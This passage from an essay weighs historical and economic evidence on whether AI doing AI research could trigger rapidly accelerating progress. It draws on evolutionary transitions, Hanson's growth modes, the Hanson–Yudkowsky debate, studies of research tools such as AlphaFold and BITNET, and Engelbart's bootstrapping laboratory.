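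The saving resembles what happens when an optimizing compiler compiles itself. If Google trains the next Gemini the same way as before, it gets the same model 1 percent sooner, and that model is no better at finding savings. Google could instead use the time for 1 percent more training, which might improve the model slightly. To sustain the process, that improvement would have to help AlphaEvolve find another saving at least as large.

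## What the history of life and of economic growth shows

Feedback loops like AlphaEvolve's are only a few years old, while natural selection has operated for more than 3.5 billion years and human economies have existed for perhaps two million. The optimizer changed several times over that history. If changes to an optimizer matter more than changes to its products, growth should have sped up most after those changes.

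### The major transitions in evolution

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions", in which living things began to store and pass on information in a new way. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives the eight as replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms, colonies and human societies. Szathmáry's *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) cut the list to seven. The table's last column applies his account to how evolution searches.

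| Transition | What happened | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Separate genes came to share a compartment, and later a chromosome | Selection acted on whole teams of genes |
| Genetic code | Proteins took over most chemical work from RNA | Enzymes no longer had to copy themselves, so they could take many more forms |
| Complex cells | One cell took in another, which became its power supply; sex arose at around the same time | Cells could afford more genes, and sex recombined them |
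| Plastids | Complex cells took in bacteria that live on sunlight | Probably little, since the main gain was photosynthesis |
| Many-celled organisms | Cells stayed together and divided the work | Cells could pass on their type without a change in DNA |
| Animal societies | Animals formed colonies with specialized members | Animals could learn from one another |
| Human societies | People who were not relatives cooperated through language | Skills could accumulate without a change in genes |

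The genetic code is the clearest case of a change to the optimizer. Before it existed, the same RNA molecules had to both carry information and do chemical work. A larger chemical alphabet would have made them better at the chemical work but harder to copy accurately. Once proteins did the chemical work, evolution could produce designs that no self-copying molecule could have had. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* credits Maynard Smith and Szathmáry with the general point that a change in how inheritance works alters what can evolve afterwards.

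Language made a similar difference. A new system of inheritance usually starts with only a few types to pass on, which Szathmáry calls limited heredity. Heredity becomes unlimited when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. Language became unlimited in this sense, so human culture could keep accumulating.

Szathmáry dropped sex from the list, although it affects how evolution searches. A mating pair does not become part of a larger organism or reproduce as a unit, so it fails his test for a new kind of individual. He also thinks sex arose together with complex cells, which might never have evolved without it.

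Biologists organize the history of life around cells, DNA and sex, and in the essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky takes this as evidence of how powerful such changes are. He adds that a good programmer would think of all three in the first ten minutes. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry were looking for changes in inheritance when they made their list, so it can't show that other changes mattered less.

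Some changes of the same kind had very little effect. About 60 million years ago an amoeba-like cell called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthetic bacterium, much as the ancestors of plants had done, but no new kingdom of life followed. Multicellular life arose more than twenty times but produced spectacular forms only among plants, animals and fungi. Szathmáry calls the minor cases "limited transitions". These cases suggest that a change to the optimizer has large effects only when other conditions are right.

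### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998) tried to measure how much each transition sped up growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he combined estimates of world population and output with the growth of animal brains. He found that a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, describe the record well.

| Period | What grew | Doubling time | Speedup over the period before |
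|---|---|---|---|
| Animal evolution | Largest brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | World output, estimated from population | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | World output | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | World output | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The 6.3 years is the doubling time in Hanson's model once the change to industry is complete. The economy has actually been doubling about every 15 years, so in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he puts the industrial speedup at about 60 times. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single curve of ever-accelerating growth, which reaches infinity in 2004.

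In 2008 Hanson argued from these figures that most of the value of innovation comes from enormous numbers of small improvements, and that even computers and the atomic bomb had no clear effect on world growth. Perhaps four innovations did: those behind animal brains, human brains, farming and industry. In his account, each made innovation at least sixty times as fast, in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. The first farmers were not much better at feeding themselves than the foragers around them, but they improved faster.

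Hanson's later list, in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), keeps farming and industry but replaces the two kinds of brain with natural selection and human culture. He now thinks all four worked mainly by spreading innovations faster, and that better ways of creating them mattered less. One reader objected that spreading and creating innovations are hard to separate, because people who copy a method also change it.

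Hanson argued against Yudkowsky, but he too takes acceleration seriously. If the pattern continues, he expects another jump within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. Naam and Vinding are right that people have always used their best tools to make better ones. But on Hanson's figures, this made growth about 250 times faster and then another 60 times faster, while people's brains stayed much the same.

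### Testing Yudkowsky's ranking

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson derived predictions from Yudkowsky's account. A new optimizer, such as natural selection or human brains with culture, should bring the largest jumps in growth. Improvements to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing and science, should bring much smaller ones. Object-level inventions should matter least, even when they make other inventions possible.

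Hanson first checked this against five dramatic events in the fossil record: cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like bacteria (3.5 billion), complex cells (1.8 billion), sex, which he listed with a question mark (1.1 billion), and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two of the five improved the optimizer, and none introduced a new one. He wrote that the beginning of human culture is barely noticeable next to these events. A reader disagreed, pointing out that North America's largest animals disappeared around the time people arrived.

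Hanson admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a strong test. Fossils can also date a form of life, but they don't measure how fast anything was improving. Natural selection probably began among molecules before there were cells, so no fossil could show how much difference the start of selection made.

The economic record is better. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the arrival of humans should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. By Hanson's figures, all three increases in growth were similar in size, with farming's the largest.

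The proposed causes also fit the history badly. Hanson took Yudkowsky to credit farming to writing and industry to scientific thinking. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little to help their crops. Hanson thinks farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect. Hanson suspects that the decisive change for industry was a network of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. As weak support, he notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy still took about a century to double.

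Part of this criticism is wrong. Yudkowsky's argument never required writing to have caused farming, and a few months later he argued that farming had led to writing. But that order makes farming harder for him to explain, because seeds and livestock belong to the object level and came before the largest jump in the table.

Yudkowsky replies that Hanson should plot output against the amount of optimization that went into it, not against time. Farming fed more people, so more thinking went into everything, and output could speed up without anyone thinking better. The distinction is reasonable, but nobody has drawn his graph for any of these periods. In making it, he also concedes that a change at the object level can speed up growth enormously if it multiplies the number of minds.

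### How long writing would take to show

Hanson points out that sex, language, writing and computers left no visible change in growth when they appeared. A later reader of the debate replied that we shouldn't expect one. On this view, writing matters because it lets people keep information, and deeper improvements take longer to affect the things people make.

If writing sped up economic growth only gradually, estimates of ancient populations are too rough to reveal it. When output doubles every 900 years, it grows by about 0.08 percent a year. If writing had doubled that rate at once, output a century later would have been about 8 percent higher than without writing. But suppose writing only helped people find better methods, and those methods raised the growth rate gradually until it had doubled after a thousand years. Output would then have been 0.4 percent higher after the first century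 and less than 50 percent higher after the full thousand years.

So the absence of a jump does not show that writing was unimportant. But if the theory allows a delay of any length, almost no evidence can count against it. If writing can take five thousand years to show its effect, a supporter can credit it with the Industrial Revolution, and a supporter of the plow could do the same. Hanson suggests, as a compromise, that such inventions may have been necessary but not sufficient.

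He concedes that, other things being equal, changes nearer the meta level are probably stronger. But he doubts that an AI would gain much from being able to change itself, since it may not know which changes would be useful. EURISKO, which introduced bugs whenever it rewrote its own control code, is a fair example.

### Did better brains get harder to evolve?

Yudkowsky puts more weight on the evolution of the human brain than on economic history. In 2008 he argued that its later stages did not take exponentially longer than the earlier ones. In 2013 he considered the objection that he had chosen fossils with convenient dates and that most of the improvement might have come early. He answered that tools, campfires and brain sizes all suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

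He also had an argument that doesn't depend on dates. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with less. If more thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose room is already bright enough spends less on light when bulbs become more efficient. Instead, the brains of human ancestors grew, and ours are about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and that intelligence did not require exponentially more hardware.

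Population genetics limits how far the returns could have fallen. If a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*, its chance of spreading through a population of size *N* is about 2*s*, and the time it needs is about

2 · ln(*N*) / *s* generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a tenth of that advantage, the chance is 0.6 percent and the time is 8,750 generations. Humans and chimpanzees last shared ancestors a few hundred thousand generations ago. If every improvement since then had been that weak, and each had depended on the one before, there would have been time for only a few dozen. If the benefit of each new improvement had kept shrinking, the process would nearly have stopped.

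This is a better argument than the one from fossil dates, but it relies on a measure of offspring, not intelligence. Yudkowsky admits that if people competed for the cleverest mates, a slight advantage in thinking could bring a large advantage in offspring. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger over time, so a steady rise in ability may have required increasingly strong selection. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that the pressure for bigger brains had weakened by the end of the period. The evidence rules out steeply diminishing returns for most of the period but does not establish increasing returns.

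Yudkowsky expects AI engineers to make each improvement more easily than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. But he allows that the early steps might be much easier for them and the last ones only slightly easier. In that case, AI progress could slow down in the range where human evolution did not.

### Brains or culture

Humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no human could have done it alone. Yudkowsky himself raises the possibility that human success owes more to communication than to better brains. If so, the gain may have been a one-time result of crossing a threshold, since going from no shared knowledge to a little might help a species far more than going from a little to a lot. He replies that people may be barely past the threshold, because they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another.

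In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope builds an argument on this possibility to address the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods used to control it, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. He starts from the fact that nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

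On this account, human brains had been learning quickly all along, and the jump came when culture stopped the results from being lost, not because brains suddenly became much better. AI developers already keep what their models learn, because they put most of their computation into one large model instead of splitting it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. Pope concludes that AI already has the benefit that caused the human jump, so that jump gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

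Two replies dispute different parts of this. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* points out that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Young animals imitate their parents, and about a tenth of the neurons in some parts of a monkey's cortex respond both to its own hand movements and to the same movements by others. If passing on knowledge was such an easy gain, it is odd that evolution left most of it unused for so long. Nobody knows whether the decisive change was fire, language or the start of cultural evolution itself. The reply also questions how well AI preserves its learning. If someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model would not retain it in a new conversation.

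*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* accepts more of Pope's history but not his conclusion. It argues that AIs doing AI research resemble people working out how to teach other people, the process Pope credits for the sudden jump in human abilities. It also argues that if human abilities had risen slowly over millions of years, most people would count that as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did happen must be some evidence for one. This reasoning is sound, but the strength of the evidence depends on how similar the two processes are.

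Pope's argument also supports skeptics less than its title suggests. People have never been able to change the architecture of their own brains, so human history contains no example of the feedback that AI research might create. Pope thinks such feedback could still produce fast progress, though probably a smaller jump than culture produced. If Pope is right, human history is equally poor evidence for and against an intelligence explosion.

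### Few events on one planet

All these arguments rely on very little data. Hanson has only three ratios between growth rates, and his doubling time for the hunting period is based on rough guesses. He estimates that there were about 10,000 early humans two million years ago and about 4 million around 10,000 years ago. These two endpoints alone give a doubling time of about 230,000 years if growth was steady in between. Genetic evidence is consistent with steady growth but does not prove it. A million years without growth followed by a sudden burst would give the same average.

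Economists disagree even about the centuries with the best records. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, has tended to rise by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. The amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods. Hanson's periods could still hold, because productivity is not the same as total output. But one industrial jump in Hanson's data looks like three smaller ones in Philippon's, so anyone looking for causes has to decide whether to explain one jump or three.

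A deeper problem with using the history of life as evidence is that people could only have evolved on a planet where every step needed to produce them had happened. Even if a change like the origin of complex cells usually led to no further advances, any species able to wonder about it would see an unbroken series of successes in its own past.

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) discusses a well-known argument of this kind, made by the physicist Brandon Carter in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as the Sun lasts. But if intelligent life normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, then the few planets where it does evolve will mostly produce it late. Carter concluded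 that at least one step on the way to humans was extremely unlikely. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted him, but they propose that there may have been no such steps, and that each stage could happen only once Earth's surface could support it.

The same doubt applies to the evolution of the human brain. It may have gone smoothly because improving a mind is easy, or because we descend from the one line in which it happened to go smoothly. This problem affects farming much less, because people would have been around to wonder about growth even without farming. Farming also began independently in six places, as a reader of *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* noted.

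## Measured effects of inventions that make inventing easier

Nobody can measure how farming changed the pace of invention, but economists can estimate the effect of later research tools by comparing people who had them with similar people who didn't.

The classic case is hybrid corn. Breeders fertilize corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line is nearly uniform, and then cross the lines. The offspring can yield much more than ordinary corn, but a hybrid that does well in Iowa may fail in Texas, so farmers had no hybrid to plant until breeders developed one for their area. Evenson and Kislev (2005) credit the economist Zvi Griliches with seeing that hybridization was therefore the "invention of a method of invention".

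Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the seed in each state and district:

share of corn land = *K* / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bt*))

*K* is the ceiling that the share approaches, *b* is the speed, *t* is time in years, and *a* shifts the curve earlier or later. The share rises from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths in 4.4/*b* years. Griliches attributed much of the difference between areas to profit. Seed companies came first to the places where they could sell most, and farmers switched fastest where they gained most. His curves measure how fast the products of the method spread, not how much faster breeders invented.

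Hybridization helps only plant and animal breeders, but Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that AI could become a method of invention useful in many fields. They contrast this with automation such as factory robots, which makes existing production cheaper. A method of invention can have a larger effect because it also speeds up later inventions. This can happen without any change to the inventors' brains, as it did with the corn breeders.

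### Printing, BITNET and the Kinect

The printing press made it much cheaper to copy other people's findings, but economists had found no sign of its effect in data for whole economies. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) compared cities instead. About 200 of the more than 1,000 European cities in its data had a press by 1500, and over the next century those cities grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar ones.

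Printers might have picked cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz, where European printing began, as a check. A city near Mainz was more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects, and cities with early presses still grew more. This check works only if being close to Mainz didn't help a city in some other way, such as through trade along the Rhine. Population is also a poor measure of invention, and a city that grows by attracting people from its neighbors adds nothing to the total population.

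BITNET, an early computer network, brought email to American universities in the 1980s. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) compared when universities joined the network with who wrote papers together in seven leading engineering journals. Connected universities collaborated more. Middle-ranking universities gained most, largely by working with top-ranking ones, and the effect was strongest between universities in the same place. So email seems to have helped people who could also meet. But universities chose when to connect, and those that already planned to collaborate had more reason to connect early.

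*ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* examines the same network's effect on patenting. After a university joined the network, inventors connected to that university patented substantially more, mainly in new teams and on subjects close to science. Company inventors without university connections showed no such increase, so a general boom in patenting is an unlikely explanation.

Microsoft's Kinect was a cheap motion-sensing camera for video games. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a device that automated much of the work of tracking movement. *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories* (Furman and Teodoridis, 2020) treats its arrival as close to an experiment, because nobody in research had expected it. Computer scientists and electrical engineers produced more research afterwards, and on topics further from their earlier work.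 The change was greater among people who had not worked on motion sensing before. The number and topics of papers don't measure how valuable the research was, and the study covers only one device in a small part of engineering.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. Finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, biologists got access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

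Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that structural biologists went on publishing experimental structures at about the same rate after AlphaFold's predictions became available. Experiments were still useful because predictions are sometimes wrong and usually show a protein in its default shape, while a biologist may want to know how that shape changes when a drug binds to it. Many laboratories used the predictions to help with their experiments. The most common way to interpret X-ray data from a protein is to start from the known shape of a similar one, which used to be difficult when no similar protein had a known shape. By the end of the study period, more than half of the laboratories that used this method on such proteins and reported their starting point had used an AlphaFold prediction.

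To see what happened in the rest of biology, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared those whose shapes biologists already knew with those whose shapes were new to them. Other basic research on proteins with newly predicted shapes rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to proteins with known shapes, and the increase reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. Early drug research, measured by tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, showed no such increase, although that estimate is imprecise.

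Proteins with known shapes started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the other group, so Hill and Stein had to assume that research on both groups would otherwise have grown by the same percentage. Their figures also measure the difference between the groups, not growth in the total. Suppose biologists write 100 papers a year about each group, then write ten of those papers about the other group instead. The ratio becomes 110 to 90, which looks like a gain of 22 percent even though the total is still 200 papers.

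*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins by how much of their shape AlphaFold predicts with confidence. For a protein whose whole shape is predicted with confidence, the number of new experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and follow-up work on proteins already in the public archive rose by 64 percent. The number of proteins entering the archive for the first time did not increase. Those that did enter tended to be close relatives of known proteins, and structures with unfamiliar shapes became less common.

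This could affect AlphaFold's successors, because they learn from the structures that laboratories publish. If a tool draws people toward familiar proteins, the next version will have more detailed data about those proteins and fewer examples of others. Improving the tool can therefore make one kind of further improvement harder, through its effect on what people choose to study.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Before AlphaFold, the share of novel proteins among new structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. Most of the shift came from papers that cite AlphaFold.

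The studies differ in what they compare and how they define novelty. Sun and colleagues assume that the old decline would have continued without AlphaFold, while Mohnen and Gans compare proteins in the same years and have to adjust for AlphaFold predicting well-studied families best. To judge novelty, Sun and colleagues check whether anyone had already studied a similar protein, and Mohnen and Gans mainly check whether that exact protein was in the archive. Both teams conclude that AlphaFold changed what people work on, but it is still unclear whether it broadened or narrowed the field.

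AI may also have changed who does research. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that lower-ranked universities benefited in the competition for space in top journals, which resembles what happened with BITNET.

### AI use across the sciences

One widely cited result, from Toner-Rodgers's 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, is unusable. The paper reported large gains from AI in the laboratory of an American materials company, but in 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings.

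In the largest of the remaining studies, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers a year as those who don't, but that papers using AI collectively cover a range of topics about 5 percent narrower than other papers in the same field. Most of the period studied predates language models, so "AI" here usually means older methods of finding patterns in data.

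A threefold difference is far too large to credit to the tool. Scientists with more money, data or ambition are probably more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues still find an advantage when they compare people with similar early careers, but this comparison can't remove every difference between them.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed the same researchers over time. They used a program to detect signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. After a researcher's first flagged abstract, output was 36 percent higher on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 53 percent higher in biology and 60 percent higher in the social sciences.

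Three economists, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, pointed out that this method can produce an increase from nothing. The month before the first flag contains no flagged papers, by definition, so it tends to be a month with few papers. If the program flags a share *p* of papers completely at random, expected output in that month is too low by a factor of 1 − *p*. When output returns to normal, it appears to have risen by a factor of

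1 / (1 − *p*)

The program's more lenient setting flagged 14.7 percent of papers, which would give a false increase of 17 percent.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the problem is real but show that it can't explain everything. They found that people who had started using AI in 2023 produced 17 to 25 percent more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, depending on the setting. The same test on data from before ChatGPT found no such increase. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no control group, so it would also count anything else that raised output between those years. When they used a control group that included future AI users, which should make the estimate too low, the increase was about 7 percent. They don't claim that AI caused any of these increases, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review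 Arms Race* (2026), which reviews this research, also treats the question as unsettled.

More papers may not mean more knowledge, since AI has made it easy to make a weak paper sound impressive. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among papers written with it.

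The best causal evidence comes from an experiment by Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*. They randomly divided 31,020 preprints from early 2024 into two groups and emailed AI-written feedback to the authors in one group. Over the next month, these authors posted 12.55 percent more revisions than the other group. Few people revise a preprint in any given month, so the increase was one extra revision for every 200 papers. The other group received no email, so some authors may have responded to the reminder rather than the feedback. The experiment also tested only one round of comments, a very small part of what AI can do for a researcher.

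*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that many long-running trends in language, methods and collaboration across science as a whole continued unchanged after 2022. Kusumegi and colleagues' original data end in June 2024, before the release of models that reason at length before they answer. These studies measure the effects of much weaker AI than researchers have now, and mostly its effects as a writing aid.

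### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case they examined, although it should keep rising if new methods of invention keep arriving. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and they calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

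The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research productivity, meaning each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. It also fell for crop yields, including corn, although breeders had used hybridization for decades. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen about 41-fold since the 1930s.

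This doesn't show that research on chips had poor returns. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years means that the research effort doubled every ten years, while the number of transistors doubled every two. That makes *r*, the returns to research effort, about 5. (Some of this may be due to better computers. The count includes what companies spent on them, but not how much more computing they got for each dollar.)

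A new tool often helps the people who use it, sometimes a great deal, but growth in the whole economy hardly changes. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for more than a century, even as computers, gene sequencing and the internet arrived. Part of the reason may be that some measured gains only reflect effort moving from one place to another, as in the example of the 200 papers. Economists have also proposed explanations in which the gains are real.

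### Slow spread

A tool can't affect the whole economy until many people use it well. AlphaFold spread unusually fast, but papers citing it accounted for only 20.5 percent of the new structures deposited in 2024. Sun and colleagues found that its use followed the same kind of S-shaped curve as the adoption of hybrid corn, and that the first 18 months of data were enough to predict the later slowdown. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue that the amount by which better AI raises scientific output depends on how many scientists are experts in using it.

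If this is the main obstacle, a tool that replaces more of a researcher's own work might spread faster, because its users would need less skill and a company could copy it. But laboratories would still have to learn when to trust the tool and reorganize their work around it, which took them time even with AlphaFold.

Slow adoption explains why a tool from 2021 has not yet changed the growth rate. It does not explain Bloom and colleagues' results well, because those cover several decades in which computers reached practically every laboratory.

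### Faster work on one step

The drug results for AlphaFold suggest another explanation, which is that it may have sped up a step that wasn't the main source of delay. Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, repeats a comparison to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist design a molecule that binds to it. But a company first has to learn through experiments on cells and animals that the protein matters in some disease, and later has to run clinical trials. Hill and Stein suggest that the early disease research may now be catching up for the newly predicted proteins.

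This explanation is the most favorable to people who expect AI to be different. If a tool does one-tenth of the work instantly, the project gets only 11 percent faster, but a tool that does 99 percent of it instantly makes the project a hundred times faster. A long record of tools that each took over a small part of the work would then provide little evidence about a tool that took over nearly all of it.

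None of the tools in these studies did all the work of choosing a question, designing the study, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. A system that did could remove many delays at once, but it could not make cells divide faster or shorten the years it takes to see whether a patient stays well.

### Harder problems

The explanation that best fits the long decline is that each advance makes the next one harder, and new tools mostly offset the added difficulty. At Intel, for example, more complex chips used up the engineers' extra computing power. On this view, the tools made a large difference, because growth would have slowed without them. Nobody can observe how growth would have gone without the tools, so it is hard to test how much difference they made.

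The effect of a good tool can be hard to see in a steady trend. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, required about 7 percent more research effort every year. A tool that made every chip researcher 20 percent more productive, roughly the gain Kusumegi and colleagues found in their before-and-after comparison, would have covered less than three years of that increase. After that, companies would have had to resume hiring at the old rate.

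The same reasoning applies to a tool that replaces more of the researcher's work, but the initial gain is larger. Making chip researchers ten times as productive would have offset about 34 years of rising research difficulty. To raise the growth rate permanently, the tool would also have to keep getting better at research, as an AI that does AI research might, and improve faster than the problems got harder.

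## Studies of people who think with writing, notation and computers

A research tool that made its users better thinkers would have a more lasting effect, because they would bring better judgment to designing the next tool. Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory was the closest real example Hanson gave of UberTool, based a research program on this hope.

### Engelbart's framework

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) described a person at work as one part of a larger system that also includes artifacts, language, methodology and training. A carpenter's artifacts include saws and pencils, his language includes the names of joints, and his methodology is the order in which he plans and cuts. Training gives him the skill to use all three. Engelbart called this an H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

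He expected the trained person and the tools together to show more intelligence than the person alone, though he did not expect to increase anyone's native intelligence. In that sense, he wrote, the development of artificial intelligence "has been going on for centuries". Chollet and Vinding took much the same view decades later.

Engelbart thought one small improvement could affect everything a person does. He imagined a writing machine that could copy any printed passage when the writer ran a pen-like reader over it. Writers could then put down their thoughts in any order and rearrange them quickly. That would make it practical to keep more complicated notes, and with those notes, writers could work in more complicated ways.

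Engelbart also suspected that the physical means of writing affect how people think. To test this, he and his colleagues wrote with a pencil tied to a brick. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger when they hurried, and were tired after writing a passage twice. He supposed that a civilization with only such pencils would have kept different records and attempted less calculation. He may be right, but the test shows only that a bad tool makes writing harder while people are using it.

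Engelbart planned to have four to six people improve tools for computer programming, specifically the programming they did in their own research, so that each improvement would help them make the next. He called this bootstrapping. He chose programming partly because anyone can check a program by running it, which is also why AlphaEvolve works on programs. He expected the gains to be obvious without careful measurement, and thought the group should become more scientific if they weren't after a year.

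### What became of the laboratory

Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute built one large program, the oN-Line System (NLS), and did their own work in it. On December 9, 1968, they demonstrated it for ninety minutes to more than a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, showing a mouse, linked text, windows, shared documents and live video calls. According to the Computer History Museum, the team had already built early versions of many of the main features of computing over the next forty years.

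*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) reports that Engelbart volunteered to run the information center for the ARPANET, the military-funded forerunner of the internet, and hoped that people on the network would take up NLS. The system's shared Journal collected more than 30,000 entries inside the laboratory in five years, but many outside users found NLS hard to learn and already had simpler email programs. Richard Watson, who helped manage the laboratory, wrote in 1973 that his colleagues had often seen users' needs in terms of NLS and so had sometimes misjudged those needs.

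By then several of the original developers had left for a new Xerox research center nearby. In 1972 Engelbart tried to improve the human side of his system. He put the staff into discussion groups that met for at least two hours a week, and later offered to pay half the cost of a self-awareness course. In the groups, staff complained about his leadership, and there was more conflict at the end of the experiment than at the start. Government grants ran out, and the institute sold the project in 1977. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity*, Engelbart had come to think that people's habits and organizations were harder to change than their tools and held the whole system back more.

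### Two explanations

Hanson blamed the lack of thousands of small insights, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much. The laboratory's history fits this explanation fairly well. NLS suited the people who had spent years building it, and a larger community might have found its faults sooner.

Yudkowsky argues in Hanson and Yudkowsky that Engelbart's system was "insufficiently recursive" because it helped with only the visible part of thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the mental work of writing went into struggling with a typewriter, and expected easier editing to bring a 20 percent improvement, he would get 2 percent. A mouse doesn't help with the rest of the work, which is finding good arguments and sentences through brain processes that people can't observe in themselves.

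Yudkowsky adds that Engelbart imagined users who were as capable as himself, and that no software could turn an average user into another Engelbart. A small laboratory also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up the total by only 0.5 percent.

These percentages are illustrations. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a measurement of how much NLS helped its makers improve NLS, and the loss of staff and money could have stopped even a stronger feedback loop. A reader of the debate objected that Engelbart's plan had largely succeeded, though in the world at large. Yudkowsky agreed that the mouse had spread around the world, but said it had contributed slowly to ordinary economic growth.

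His explanation requires that a large part of thinking is hidden and that tools can't affect most of that part. Psychologists have studied this by comparing what people can do with and without a tool.

### Numerals and number words

In 1991 the psychologists Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished the effects a technology has while people use it from the changes that remain after they stop. A notation can have a very large effect of the first kind.

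In 1995, Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman compared how much people have to remember when they calculate with different numeral systems. To multiply 30 by 200 in our numerals, you mainly have to remember that three times two is six, because the position of each digit shows whether it stands for tens or hundreds. The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with 27 letters, one for each unit, each ten and each hundred. Three was γ and thirty was λ, so the symbols didn't show that the two were related. Someone learning the products of the Greek letters pair by pair would have to memorize 378 of them, compared with 45 for our nine digits.

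Zhang and Norman analyzed the steps of a calculation but did not time people doing it. Their analysis still explains how someone can calculate far better without a better memory, by keeping part of the problem on paper.

Number words help people think in a similar way, without anything written down. Engelbart gave the example of a shepherd who can remember that he has 27 sheep instead of remembering what each one looks like. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported that the language of the Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, has no word for any exact quantity. When the researchers showed speakers ten objects and took them away one at a time, some began using the word previously translated as "one" when six were left.

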